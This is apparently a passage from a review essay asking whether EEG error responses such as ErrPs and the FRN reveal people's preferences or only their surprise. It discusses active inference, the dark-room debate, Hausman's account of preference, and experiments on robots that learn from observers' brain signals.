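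### Active inference and the two meanings of "expect"

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, a theory that represents an organism's preferences as prior expectations about what it will encounter. Active inference belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the difference between the two. The brain can do this by revising the prediction or by acting to change the input.

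According to the theory, a person's brain "expects" a body temperature of about 37°C. When the room gets cold, signals from the body conflict with this expectation and produce a prediction error. The brain would normally revise a wrong prediction, but it assigns this one such high precision, or confidence, that evidence of cold hardly changes it. It can then reduce the error only by warming the body. To do that, it predicts the sensations of walking to the heater, and reflexes move the muscles until the actual sensations match. The theory therefore explains why someone who wants to be warm walks to the heater, without mentioning a separate desire for warmth.

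This is an unusual sense of "expecting". The blog post *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* points out that anybody who steps outside in Antarctica will predict being uncomfortably cold. It recommends calling the target a "set point", a clearer term from a rival theory. A thermostat's set point of 20°C is the temperature it is meant to maintain, not a forecast of the room's temperature.

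Suppose a traveller in Antarctica forecasts a 0.9 probability of being cold for the next hour, but the prior expectation in their brain gives cold a probability of only 0.05. If they are then cold, the surprise is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, relative to the forecast and −ln 0.05, or about 3, relative to the prior expectation. If they instead come across a heated hut and get warm, the figures are about 2.3 and 0.05. The more surprising outcome is therefore the hut relative to the forecast, but the cold relative to the prior expectation. An engineer who appeals to active inference to show that ErrPs reveal preferences would need evidence that the ErrP tracks surprise relative to the prior expectation.

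*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, distinguishes two versions of predictive processing that differ on whether desires are separate from beliefs. In the older version, which they call optimistic, the same predictions serve as both. The organism has to keep predicting that it will be warm and well fed, even when its surroundings are cold and bare. The newer version stores beliefs about the environment separately from "preferred outcomes". In the paper's example, an agent prefers to see red but lives in a world where everything is blue. It learns to predict blue but still prefers red. Junker and colleagues conclude that the agent has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, even though the mathematics describes both as probabilities.

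The newer models choose among plans by computing "expected free energy" for each and favouring plans with a low total. One part of the total favours plans that would reduce the agent's uncertainty. The other part, called risk, measures how far a plan's likely outcomes are from the preferred ones:

risk = Σ q · ln(q / c)

Here q is the forecast probability of an outcome if the agent follows the plan, c is its probability in the agent's preferred distribution, and the sum runs over all outcomes. For the traveller, c is 0.05 for cold and 0.95 for warm. If the chance of cold is 0.9 outside and 0.1 in the hut, the risk is about 2.4 for staying outside and about 0.02 for going to the hut, so the traveller goes to the hut.

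In such a model, the preferred outcomes affect what the agent decides to do, but its surprise at an event can come entirely from its beliefs about the environment. An ErrP that reflected this surprise would therefore carry no direct information about preferences, even if active inference were the correct theory of the brain. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* allows for agents with no relevant preferences, such as a laboratory volunteer who judges which way a cloud of dots is moving and can be wrong without caring about the direction.

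Some researchers have tried to join preference and expectation again by having agents learn their preferences from experience. Junker and colleagues discuss a model by Sajid and colleagues (2021) in which an agent comes to prefer the outcomes it observes most often. In simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles. By the same rule, the owner of a clumsy robot would come to prefer clumsiness, when they may only have stopped being surprised by it.

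### The dark room

The best-known objection to these theories is that an organism that wanted only to minimize surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection as a conversation in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*. Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model. Sensory input in a dark room has low entropy, H(s), because it hardly varies, but organisms minimize H(s | m), their average surprise given their own model m of the world. Humans leave a dark room because their model predicts light, food and company, while animals that evolved to live in caves expect darkness and stay.

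Thornton, an information theorist, worries that this makes the theory true by definition. He imagines several camera robots at a football match, each with a patch of pink in its picture. One calculates probabilities from the statistics of the image, finds nothing unusual and does nothing. Another has a model of football and the wider world, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Both are minimizing surprise under their own models. If we can choose the model freely, we can describe almost any behaviour this way, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could fit any reward function to a person's behaviour by choosing a suitable planner. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. He adds that evolution limits the choice of model, because organisms with bad models die out.

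In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) object that Friston's reply explains why people leave the room in a way that could explain almost any behaviour. If we leave because we predict that we will leave, we could equally say that we dance because we predict that we won't stand still. They compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticized as either false or empty. Hunger doesn't solve the problem either, because someone lying in the dark could predict their growing hunger perfectly, and, in the words they quote from the philosopher Colin Klein, "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it".

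Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that brains are biased towards optimistic predictions. Evolution built in some of these, such as the prediction of adequate blood sugar, and people acquire others through habit or from those around them. A prediction's precision determines whether the brain acts to fulfil it or revises it to fit the evidence. In a hunger striker, for example, political expectations temporarily have higher precision than expectations about food. On this account, desires and predictions differ only in how readily the brain revises them in response to evidence.

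In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply that we can't say which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the person desires. A day of solitary meditation is an optimistic prediction for an ascetic but may not be for anyone else. They also describe someone who predicts that they will drink too much on a night out and asks friends to stop them. If people acted to make their predictions come true, this prediction should make the person drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues could say that the prediction of drunkenness has too little precision to drive action. But then they need to explain why the prediction of staying sober has more precision when the person thinks it less likely to come true, and the obvious explanation is that the person wants to stay sober.

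Another reply relies on curiosity. *Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, argues that an organism that minimizes surprise over the long term should explore now, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. This is a plausible reason to leave the room, but it does not explain everything people do outside it. Sun and Firestone mention replaying a favourite song, which teaches the listener almost nothing, and a terminally ill patient who takes a long-awaited trip.

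Klein had already argued in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that the proposed solutions either fail to fit the evidence or require impossibly large computations. Junker and colleagues summarize a dilemma from his later work. The prediction "I drink when I am thirsty" must resist evidence, or a thirsty person could stop predicting that they will drink. Yet someone who learns that the water is contaminated must be able to give up that prediction. An exception for contaminated water would not be enough, because the theory would also need exceptions for religious fasts, hunger strikes and every other reason not to drink. It is much simpler to suppose that the person's beliefs about the water change what they want to do with it.

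Newer active inference models avoid the worst problems raised in the dark-room debate by keeping forecasts separate from preferred outcomes, so the debate does not refute active inference. But because of this separation, a violated forecast cannot be read as a frustrated preference.

### Preference as a total comparison

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives a more demanding account in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), where he defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. It is comparative because a person always prefers one thing to another, and total because it reflects everything the person considers relevant. On his account, a preference is also more like a judgment than a feeling, so it can be mistaken or badly reasoned.

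No momentary brain response could be a preference in this sense. A man with paralysed arms who is shaved by a robot might have a strong ErrP whenever the razor comes near his throat, yet still prefer the robot to a human carer because it lets him shave when he likes and in private. The ErrP is a reaction to one movement, but he forms his preference by comparing two ways of living, taking into account his privacy, his independence and the razor.

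The ErrP could still be evidence of a preference. If the man reacted strongly to one razor path and weakly to another, and was equally familiar with both, that would be some reason to think he preferred the second. Hausman treats choices as evidence of preferences too, because choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her.

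We also learn little about the alternatives from a response to a single event. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, makes this point about error signals in general with the example of a toddler at teatime who refuses a kiwi, a toastie and Vegemite. Each refusal rules out one option, and the parent has to guess what to offer next. A robot that detects an ErrP is in much the same position, except that the response may not have been a refusal.

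### Which disagreements are about words

Two people could agree about everything that happens in the brain and still disagree about what to call it. They might agree that a shivering traveller's brain contains a target temperature that no weather forecast changes, but disagree about whether to call it an expectation, a desire or a set point. Hausman's account and the reward theory don't really conflict, since the former smoker can desire a cigarette in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense and prefer not to have one in Hausman's. Even Pober's disagreement with Arpaly and Schroeder is partly verbal, since both sides accept that expected reward motivates people. Their choice of words does, however, affect how much they blame an addict.

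Whether the brain stores its forecasts and targets separately and updates them differently is a factual question. So is whether the dopamine system computes reward at all, which Pober acknowledges some neuroscientists dispute. What the ErrP responds to is also a factual question, and researchers can investigate it without deciding what desire is.

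## Experiments that separate bad outcomes from unexpected ones

Researchers can test whether the brain responds to bad news or to unexpected news by telling people the odds before showing them the result. Hajcak, Holroyd and colleagues (2005), in *Brain potentials associated with expected and unexpected good and bad outcomes*, had 17 students choose one of four doors, hoping to find a ten-cent prize. Before each choice, a number on the screen showed whether one, two or three of the doors had prizes, so students were likely to pick an empty door if there was one prize and unlikely to if there were three.

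The P300 was larger after unlikely results, whether good or bad, but the FRN did not depend on the odds. The researchers measured the FRN by subtracting the response to a prize from the response to an equally likely empty door, which removes any effect of surprise alone. The difference was about 7.3 microvolts when both results were likely and 7.4 when both were unlikely.

If the FRN were a signed reward prediction error, the difference between its responses to empty doors and prizes should have been three times as large for unlikely results as for likely ones. With one 10-cent prize among four doors, a guess is worth 2.5 cents on average, so an empty door is 2.5 cents worse than expected and a prize is 7.5 cents better. With three prizes, an empty door is 7.5 cents worse and a prize is 2.5 cents better. The prediction errors for a prize and an empty door therefore differ by 5 cents when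 the results are likely and 15 cents when they are unlikely.

A second experiment, with 12 people, varied how common prizes were from one block of trials to the next and gave the same result. Hajcak and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the FRN may be sensitive to the odds only when these are more extreme than three to one. The experiments were also small enough to miss a modest effect.

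The FRN may only distinguish good results from all others. Holroyd, Hajcak and Larsen (2006), in *The good, the bad and the neutral*, tested this in five experiments. In one, people chose among three balloons that held ten cents, nothing, or a "gremlin" that stole ten cents. Each result came up a third of the time, so all three were equally surprising, and an empty balloon was worth exactly the average. Yet the empty balloon produced about as large an FRN as the gremlin. So did a symbol that gave no information about whether people had won or lost. Holroyd and colleagues conclude that the brain distinguishes results that show a goal has been met from results that don't.

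Whether a result counts as meeting the goal depends on the alternatives. In an earlier experiment that Holroyd and colleagues describe, getting nothing produced an FRN when people could have won money but not when they could only have lost it. The possible results were equally likely in both cases, so surprise can't explain the difference. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn preferences from brain signals, because the response depended on how the result compared with the other possible results. But a robot trained on such a response would treat a harmless or uninformative event as a failure.

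### Money and electric shock

In experiments that use only money, the absence of an expected reward is always bad news, so a large brain response to it could reflect either disappointment or a violated expectation. Electric shocks can separate these explanations because the omission of an expected shock is both surprising and welcome. A response that tracks bad outcomes should be larger when a person gets an unexpected shock than when an expected shock doesn't come.

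*Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2013 experiment by Talmi and colleagues that used both money and shocks. The EEG was more negative when a monetary reward unexpectedly failed to arrive than when one unexpectedly arrived. The same was true of shocks, even though a missing shock was good news. If the EEG had tracked whether outcomes were better or worse than expected (a signed reward prediction error), the difference would have reversed for shocks.

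The experimenters called this response a salience prediction error, meaning it reflects how much an event matters compared with what the person expected, whether the event is good or bad. It differs slightly from surprise, since an event's unexpected arrival and its unexpected omission can be equally surprising. If the same holds for people watching robots, someone who expects a collision and sees the robot's arm pass safely could produce the same dip as someone whose drink never comes.

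Gu and colleagues used brain imaging to look for both kinds of signal. Participants saw a cue that indicated a 25% or 75% chance of money or a shock, pressed a button to predict whether they would receive it, and then found out. Activity in some brain regions rose with the difference between the result and the prediction for both money and shocks. The researchers found no region where activity rose with this difference for money and fell with it for shocks, as a signed error would require.

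But this is weak evidence about the FRN. The clearest effect was in a region that mainly processes visual information. There was none in the anterior cingulate cortex, the part of the medial frontal cortex that researchers most often name as the FRN's source, and activity there was higher after expected results. Imaging also measures changes in blood flow over several seconds, so it can't show what produced a dip at 250 milliseconds.

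Larger collections of data have given more support to a signed signal. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Sambrook and Goslin remeasured the FRN from published waveforms and concluded that it depends on the size and likelihood of rewards, as a signed error should. However, *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing* (Hoy, Steiner and Knight, 2021) shows how a recording could look signed without containing a signed signal. Its 32 participants pressed a button when they thought a moving light had completed a circle. The researchers adjusted how accurate the timing had to be, so that people succeeded on about 83% of trials in easy blocks, which made losses surprising, and 18% in hard blocks, which made wins surprising.

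When Hoy and colleagues analysed wins and losses together, activity at the front of the scalp about 216 milliseconds after feedback followed the signed error. When they analysed them separately, they found that this effect came from two overlapping responses, a dip in voltage after losses and a rise after wins, both of which grew with the size of the error. Neither response has a sign of its own, but because they shift the voltage in opposite directions, together they look like a single scale running from bad to good.

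The distinction may not matter much to an engineer, since a decoder could use both responses to tell wins from losses. The bigger difficulty is that participants in these experiments know a plus sign means they have won, whereas someone watching a robot has to work out whether a movement was a success, and for whom.

### Errors that outnumber correct actions

In most experiments, observers see many more correct actions than errors. Pezzetta and colleagues (2018) reversed the proportions in *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*. They recorded EEG from 25 young adults in a virtual-reality room, who watched an avatar reach for a glass from the avatar's viewpoint. The avatar made errors on 70% of the trials, according to *Modulators of the Processing of Own and Observed Actions* (Albrecht, 2022), a doctoral thesis that reviews this literature. Observers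 who had learned this frequency would find a correct action more than three times as surprising as an error (S = 1.20 versus 0.36). The errors still produced the typical error response.

The correct actions, which were now rare, weakened the alpha rhythm, an oscillation of about 8 to 12 cycles per second, more than errors did. Pezzetta and colleagues interpret this as part of how people generally orient to new and infrequent events. The same EEG recording therefore contained one response to errors and another to rare events. Errors are usually rare in the training data engineers collect, and in that case a decoder can use either response to identify them.

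This experiment separates errors from rare events, but perhaps not from unexpected ones. Albrecht points out that reaching for a glass is familiar, so people may keep expecting to succeed even when most attempts in the laboratory fail. The results seem to differ for unfamiliar actions. In an imaging study by Schiffer and colleagues (2014), people who had watched incorrect knot-tying during training later showed more activity in the medial frontal cortex when they saw someone tie the knot correctly, while those who had watched correct knot-tying showed more when they saw it done incorrectly.

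Wang and colleagues (2015) found that observers had a larger dip after errors than after correct responses when half the responses were errors, but the difference disappeared when 80% were errors. Surprise alone would not explain the difference at 50%, when both outcomes were equally likely, and a reaction to errors alone would not explain why it disappeared at 80%. Perhaps both contribute, and at 80% the surprise of seeing a correct response offsets the effect of seeing an error.

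### A rival's mistakes

One person's error can benefit someone watching. De Bruijn and von Rhein (2012) used this in *Is your error my concern?* to separate an actor's error from an observer's loss. They seated 24 people in pairs, across a table from each other. The actor in each pair saw a row of five arrows and had to push a joystick as quickly as possible in the direction of the middle one. The outer arrows sometimes pointed the other way. The observer could see the middle arrow and the actor's thumbs, and had to count the errors.

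In one half of the experiment, the pair shared a bonus of ten euros and lost ten cents for every error either made. In the other half, they competed. Each started with five euros, lost ten cents for each of their own errors and gained ten cents for each of their opponent's. An error by the person being watched therefore cost the observer money in one half and earned the observer money in the other.

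In both halves, observers' voltage dipped between 150 and 300 milliseconds after an error. Averaged over the two halves, it was −2.75 microvolts after errors and −0.74 after correct responses. De Bruijn and von Rhein found no reliable difference between partners and rivals in the size or timing of this effect. Koban and colleagues (2010) had also found dips of similar size in a different task, although theirs came later for rivals. With only 24 people, the experiment can't rule out a small effect of money. But if the dip mainly reflected bad outcomes for the observer, it should have become much smaller or reversed when errors earned the observer money.

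The experiment does not separate errors from surprise. People made errors on only about one trial in seven, so an error was roughly 12 times as surprising as a correct response, whether the person was a partner or a rival. The counting task may also have contributed, because it gave observers a reason to look out for errors even when they had no reason to dislike them, as is often true of someone supervising a robot.

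Marco-Pallarés, Krämer and colleagues (2010) found in *When decisions of others matter to me* that money did matter. Performers bet 5 or 25 cents on a gamble while an observer sat beside them. Of three groups of 16 observers, one won and lost along with the performer, one lost whenever the performer won, and one had nothing at stake.

Observers who lost when the performer won had a more negative response to the performer's wins than to the performer's losses. Observers with nothing at stake showed the opposite pattern, as did those who won and lost with the performer, though in that last group the difference was reliable only for the larger bets. Surprise can't explain the reversal, because a win for the performer was the same event with the same odds in every group.

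Differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. In the arrow task, an arrow shows which way the joystick should go, so the observer can see at once that a movement is wrong. In the gambling task, no choice is right or wrong when the performer makes it, and the observer learns whether it won or lost only when a symbol appears. The response to this symbol may depend on how the result affects the observer's own money, while the response to the thumb movement depends on whether it matches the arrow.

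A robot can produce both kinds of event. An arm that swerves away from the cup it was reaching for resembles the slipping thumb, and a message that a delivery has failed resembles the gambling feedback. Engineers call both responses ErrPs, but these experiments suggest that the response to the message could reveal more about the user's interests than the response to the swerve.

### The shell game

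A correct answer can also surprise an observer. Kobza and Bellebaum (2013) tested this with a version of the shell game, which Albrecht describes. A ball lies under one of two shells. The shells rotate, and a player then points a joystick at the shell where he thinks the ball is. The observer watches from above and can always see the ball. On some trials the ball secretly moves to the other shell. The observer knows that the player has probably not noticed, and so expects him to choose the wrong shell.

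The player was fictitious, and the researchers had him choose correctly half the time, whether or not he had been tricked. Correct answers and errors were therefore equally frequent, and only the observer's knowledge of the trick made one seem more likely than the other. Errors produced the larger dip when there was no trick, but correct answers did when there was one, even though the player had found the ball.

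The dip might reflect violated expectations, but the observer's brain might instead be responding to a slip from the player's point of view. A player who believes that the ball is on the left but points to the right has made a slip, even if the ball happens to be on the right. Bellebaum and colleagues (2020) found the effect only in people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire, which makes this second explanation more plausible.

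Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, tried to separate the two explanations by making some trials harder. On these trials the shells rotated more than three times as fast, and they told their 33 observers that the player would often have to guess. They reasoned that difficulty should weaken observers' expectations without changing which answers were errors from the player's point of view. When they stopped the game and asked observers where the player would point, the trick reduced how often observers predicted a correct answer by about 35 percentage points on easy trials and 15 on hard ones.

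Albrecht and Bellebaum had predicted an effect of expectation on a dip in the EEG about a third of a second after the player's choice, but found none. They did find an effect on an earlier dip, at about 159 milliseconds, which they had decided to analyse after looking at the recordings. On easy trials, unexpected answers produced a larger early dip in the more empathetic observers, but the pattern tended to reverse on hard trials. Overall, the early dip was larger when observers had less reason to expect an answer, but this relationship was weak and came from an exploratory analysis.

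The reasoning behind the hard trials is also open to question. A player who has lost track of the ball doesn't firmly believe it is under either shell, so pointing at either one is hardly a slip. If difficulty makes slips less clear and answers less predictable, a weaker response on hard trials would fit both explanations.

A follow-up in Albrecht's thesis gives stronger evidence that expectation matters. It used the easy version of the game with 102 people and estimated from their answers how strongly each person expected a correct choice at each point in the experiment. The less an observer expected what the player did, the larger the dip between 250 and 420 milliseconds. Once the analysis included this expectation, adding whether the answer was correct, whether there had been a trick, or how empathetic the observer was did not improve it. But the follow-up had no hard trials, so it can't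 rule out that observers were responding to slips. Observers who are more confident that the player has been fooled should also be more likely to see a correct choice as a slip.

On either explanation, the response depends on what the observer thinks the player knows. Suppose a user believes a robot's camera is blocked and so expects it to pick up the wrong cup. If the robot picks up the right one, the user may have an ErrP, and a robot trained on that response would learn to avoid the correct action.

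The response may also carry little information about how serious an error is. In *Slip or fallacy?* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2023), pianists played difficult pieces while researchers recorded their EEG, and other pianists then watched silent videos of the performances. In the players, errors that missed by two keys produced a larger response than errors that missed by one. According to Albrecht's thesis, the observers had a larger dip after errors than after correct notes, but the size of the error made no difference. Small and large errors were about equally common in the videos, so a response to surprise would also be similar for both. But the observers only had to count errors and judge the player's experience, and they might have distinguished between large and small errors if they had needed to.

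### Human and machine partners

*Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* (Musco, Sacheli and colleagues, 2025) directly compared responses to people and machines. The researchers scanned 24 people who each took turns with a partner, playing one note per turn. A coloured cue showed the participant which note the partner was supposed to play. Half the time, the partner played the other note.

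The partner was either a hand on a computer mouse or a robotic piston. Participants believed, to varying degrees, that a person they had met controlled the hand, and they knew that a computer controlled the piston. The same program produced the notes in both cases. In some blocks the two notes formed a melody, and the participant lost a point if the partner made an error. In other blocks the partner's note did not affect the score.

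Errors increased activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, the anterior insula and several other regions. This increase did not differ reliably between the human and the machine, or between errors that cost a point and errors that cost nothing. The anterior cingulate cortex did not show the increase, so the ErrP may not behave the same way.

Musco and colleagues explain the activity as a response to violated expectations, but these expectations could be either demands or predictions. Participants could have learned that the partner played the wrong note half the time. If they forecast the note from the partner's record, right and wrong notes were equally surprising, with S at 0.69 for both. The difference in activity must have come from the cue, which told them which note the partner ought to play. The cue may also have led them to predict that note on each trial, despite the partner's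 record. The experiment can't separate the demand from the prediction, because the note the cue would lead them to predict was always the correct one.

The participants' behaviour did depend on whether they shared a goal with their partner. They responded about 9% more slowly after the partner's error when the notes formed a shared melody, and about 4% more slowly when they did not. The slowing was about the same whether the partner was a human or a machine. A pattern-recognition program could also classify errors as human or mechanical from the brain activity, with 71% accuracy, but only when the two players shared a goal. So the shared goal affected how people processed the error, even though it made no detectable difference to the overall size of the brain response.

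The table sets out what each experiment tried to separate and what the response turned out to follow.

| Study | What it held apart | What the signal followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hajcak and colleagues | Bad news and unlikely news | Bad news in the FRN, unlikely news in the P300 |
| Holroyd and colleagues | Losing and merely not winning | Not winning |
| Talmi and colleagues (2013) | Bad news and missing events | Missing events |
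| Pezzetta and colleagues | Errors and rare actions | Errors, with a separate alpha response to rare actions |
| De Bruijn and von Rhein | The actor's error and the observer's loss | The actor's error |
| Marco-Pallarés and colleagues | The performer's loss and the observer's loss | The observer's loss, or the performer's if the observer had no stake |
| Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020) | The observer's expectation and the player's slip | Expectation on easy trials, with a tendency to reverse on hard ones |
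| Albrecht, follow-up with 102 people | Unexpected answers and wrong answers | Unexpected answers |
| Musco and colleagues | Errors, rarity and the cost to the observer | Departure from the cued note |

### Departure from an inferred goal

Many of these results would make sense if observers infer the actor's goal and respond when the action misses it. Van Schie and colleagues (2004) found a possible mechanism in an earlier version of the arrow task, which De Bruijn and von Rhein describe. The observer's motor cortex began to prepare the correct movement before the actor moved. When the actor then made an error, activity shifted towards the incorrect movement. Observers seem to prepare the correct action themselves, and the brain could then compare it with what the actor does.

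This explanation accounts for the response to the avatar's errors, because the glass was evidently the target however often the errors occurred. It also accounts for the response to a rival's slip, because the arrow sets the same goal whether the rival's errors cost or earn the observer money. In the melody task, the observer knows the partner's goal from the cue even when nothing depends on it.

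The gambling results are harder to explain because the response followed the observer's interests. De Bruijn and von Rhein suggest that an observer who wants to win money counts an opponent's loss as a goal achieved. This is plausible, but researchers could explain almost any result this way if they decided whose goal counted in each experiment after seeing the results.

To avoid this, they could commit to a rule in advance. For example, the response might follow the actor's goal whenever the task has a visible right answer, and the observer's interests only when it has none. Suppose the observer of a gamble can see which of two boxes holds the money, but the rival choosing between them can't remember. The rule predicts a dip as the rival moves to point at the empty box, even though the observer is about to profit. If the dip comes only when the rival chooses the right box, the rule is wrong.

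The shell game challenges the explanation more directly. The player's goal is to find the ball, yet on trick trials the dip was larger when he found it. A defender could reply that his immediate goal was to point at the shell he had in mind, and that he failed to do so. The hard trials were meant to test this possibility, but the results were unclear.

Goal errors also can't be the only cause of activity in the medial frontal cortex. In an imaging study by Desmet and colleagues (2014), people watched someone use a device correctly or incorrectly, and occasionally an unrelated picture appeared on the screen instead of the result. Albrecht reports that these pictures produced some of the strongest activity in the region, stronger than errors in using the device, even though the pictures didn't show anyone failing to reach a goal. Observers probably respond to both goal errors and violated predictions,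 and the balance depends on the task and on which part of the response researchers measure.

Unlike a rare event, a goal error cannot be identified by counting how often each movement occurs. In the arrow task, a push to the left is correct if the arrow points left and an error if it points right, even if left and right pushes are equally common overall. To respond to the error, the observer has to know the goal of the push. A response that persists when errors are common therefore reflects some understanding of the task.

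But the observer may not share the actor's goal. Suppose a checkout machine scans two bottles and charges for one. The customer may have the same response as if it had charged for three, although the first mistake saves them money and the second costs them money. A machine trained on this response would learn to charge correctly, as the shop wants, without learning what the customer wants. The problem is smaller when users set the goal themselves, as they did in Kim and colleagues' gesture experiment.

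No experiment described here varied frequency, expectation, correctness and the observer's interests independently. Researchers could come closer by adding the payoffs from the arrow task to the shell game, so that the observer gained money when a partner found the ball and lost money when a rival did. If a tricked player's unexpected correct answer produced the same dip whether the player was a partner or a rival, the dip could not reflect the observer's gain or loss. Trials on which the player openly guessed would help separate a surprising answer from a slip, but observers would need some other reason to expect one answer, such as a record of which side the player usually picks when guessing.

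The observer's interests do affect brain activity, but perhaps not where EEG detects it best. In a 2009 imaging study, de Bruijn and colleagues used the arrow task's payoffs for partners and rivals. The medial frontal cortex responded to errors in both cases. The response of the ventral striatum, a deep brain structure involved in processing reward, depended on whether the error gained or lost the observer money. De Bruijn and von Rhein think it plausible that this reward-related activity does not show up in the dip recorded at the scalp.

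The observers' later behaviour also reflected their interests. De Bruijn and von Rhein describe a related experiment in which people slowed down after a partner's error, much as they did after their own, but sped up after a rival's. An engineer who recorded only the dip would see the same response to both errors and miss the difference in how quickly people next pressed a button.

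## Brain responses compared with what people choose and say

A robot that works for one person has to learn what that person wants, so it isn't enough to know that the average volunteer responds to errors. Some researchers have therefore recorded people's brain responses and asked the same people to make choices, give ratings or answer questions. If a brain response reflects preferences, it should agree with those choices and statements, and it should differ between people who want different things.

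### Cautious and daring observers

The best evidence that ErrPs reflect individual preferences comes from the wine-glass experiment. Iwane and colleagues analysed recordings of 17 people who each watched the robot arm move past the glass about 400 times. The robot's controller randomly varied how much room the arm left and how early it swerved. On average, volunteers released the joystick on 27% of the passes. Almost everyone rejected the closest passes and accepted the widest, but people disagreed about the ones in between.

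The researchers reduced each path to two numbers, how far the arm travelled and how close it came to the glass. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether a person would reject the path. They trained one version on the person's joystick releases and another on the output of the ErrP decoder, counting a path as rejected if the decoder put the probability of an error above 0.5. They tested both versions on joystick releases by the same person and by other people.

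| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy for the same person | Accuracy for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick releases | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| ErrP decoder | 89.9% | 88.1% |

A person's own brain responses predicted their releases 1.8 percentage points more accurately than another person's did (p = 0.02), a difference of about seven passes in 400. Never predicting a release would be right about 73% of the time. Most of the remaining accuracy comes from predicting what nearly everyone rejects.

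The margin is small partly because people mostly agreed. Even the classifier that learned from joystick releases did only 2.5 points better on the same person than on others, so there was little individual variation to find. The brain responses captured nearly three-quarters of it, though this estimate is imprecise because the standard error of the EEG advantage was about 0.7 points. A second analysis, which did not use the classifier, also found individual differences. The pattern of paths a person rejected had an average correlation of 0.65 with the pattern from their own ErrPs and 0.51 with the pattern from somebody else's.

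In the same table, a person's own ErrPs predicted their releases with 89.9% accuracy, barely better than the 89.7% achieved with a stranger's joystick. For a user who can't hold a joystick, an engineer could do about as well by copying the settings of someone who can as by using the user's own ErrPs.

Iwane and colleagues think that people differed in how they weighed a shorter path against the comfort of a wider margin around the glass. But their measure of distance travelled ranged only from 5.87 to 5.93, a 1% difference that volunteers are unlikely to have noticed. The smallest distance from the glass varied much more, from 0.99 to 3.10. Cautious and daring people probably differed in how close a pass they would tolerate, and may not have cared about the length of the path at all.

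### What the decoder may have detected

In this experiment, volunteers moved their hand during every rejected pass and no accepted pass. The decoder used EEG from 0.1 seconds before the joystick release to 0.4 seconds after it. For accepted passes, which had no release, the researchers used the same window around the person's average release time. The decoder could therefore have distinguished the two by detecting the decision to let go, the hand movement, or what followed the release, when the arm rose to pass over the glass and the sound of its motor changed.

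A decoder that detected only the release would still have reproduced the difference between cautious and daring people, because cautious people let go at wider passes. A direct recording of the joystick would have reproduced it even better. Iwane and colleagues used the releases both to train the decoder and to check its results. They tested it on passes outside its training data, which rules out simple memorization, but its success at predicting releases is not independent evidence that ErrPs reflect preferences.

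The earlier study by Batzianoulis and colleagues included a control experiment to address this problem. Seven volunteers took part, and a hardware fault spoiled one recording. In half of the runs, the volunteers used the joystick as usual. In the other half, the experimenter held it and never let go, even when the arm hit the glass, and the volunteers rated each completed pass from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 to 3 meant the volunteer would have released the joystick.

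Passes that people rated badly still produced an ErrP without the joystick, so the hand movement can't be the whole explanation. Batzianoulis and colleagues found no significant difference between the responses with and without the joystick, and the two average waveforms correlated at 0.87. However, they had first shifted the waveforms in time to match as closely as possible, which would make any two responses with a dip and a rise look more alike.

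The experiment was also too small to establish that the responses were the same. With six people, the smallest p-value the test could produce at any one moment was about 0.03. The researchers compared the responses at 256 moments and corrected for the number of comparisons. If they used the usual 5% threshold, they could have detected a difference only if all six people's responses had differed in the same direction at 160 or more of those moments.

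Volunteers judged the same kind of path differently depending on when they judged it. Using a joystick, they rejected about 22% of the passes, but they rejected only about 10% when rating completed passes. Batzianoulis and colleagues attribute the drop to people giving their ratings afterwards. Some of the joystick rejections may have been predictions of a collision that would not have happened, and people who saw the arm clear the glass had no reason to complain. People may also be more lenient when they can't intervene.

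Cautious and daring observers may therefore differ in what they expect rather than in what they prefer. Two people might care equally about the glass but disagree about how likely the arm is to hit it. The one who thinks a collision is more likely will let go sooner and may have an ErrP at wider passes. If the robot treats this as a preference for wide margins, it will keep its distance even after the person has learned to trust it. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people to estimate the chance of a collision on each path, then checking whether the two groups still respond differently to paths they consider equally risky.

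### Whether the robot learned what people wanted

Batzianoulis and colleagues also tested whether a robot trained on ErrPs would need less correction. In their first experiment, eight people corrected 60 of 224 passes before the robot adapted to them and 9 of 336 afterwards. In the second, five people had the robot pick up objects and put them down on a cluttered table, and corrections fell from 41 of 192 trials to 24 of 320. The robot ended up passing closer to the glass for some people than for others, and its final settings were more like those of the paths people had accepted than those of the paths they had corrected.

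These results suggest that the signal is useful, but the robot might have improved without it. It started with three or five random paths and generated a new one between them. Such a path is rarely extreme, so people would probably have corrected it less often even if the robot had ignored their EEG. Comparisons with a robot that weighted all paths equally and one trained on another person's responses would have shown how much the brain signal contributed and how much of that contribution was specific to the individual.

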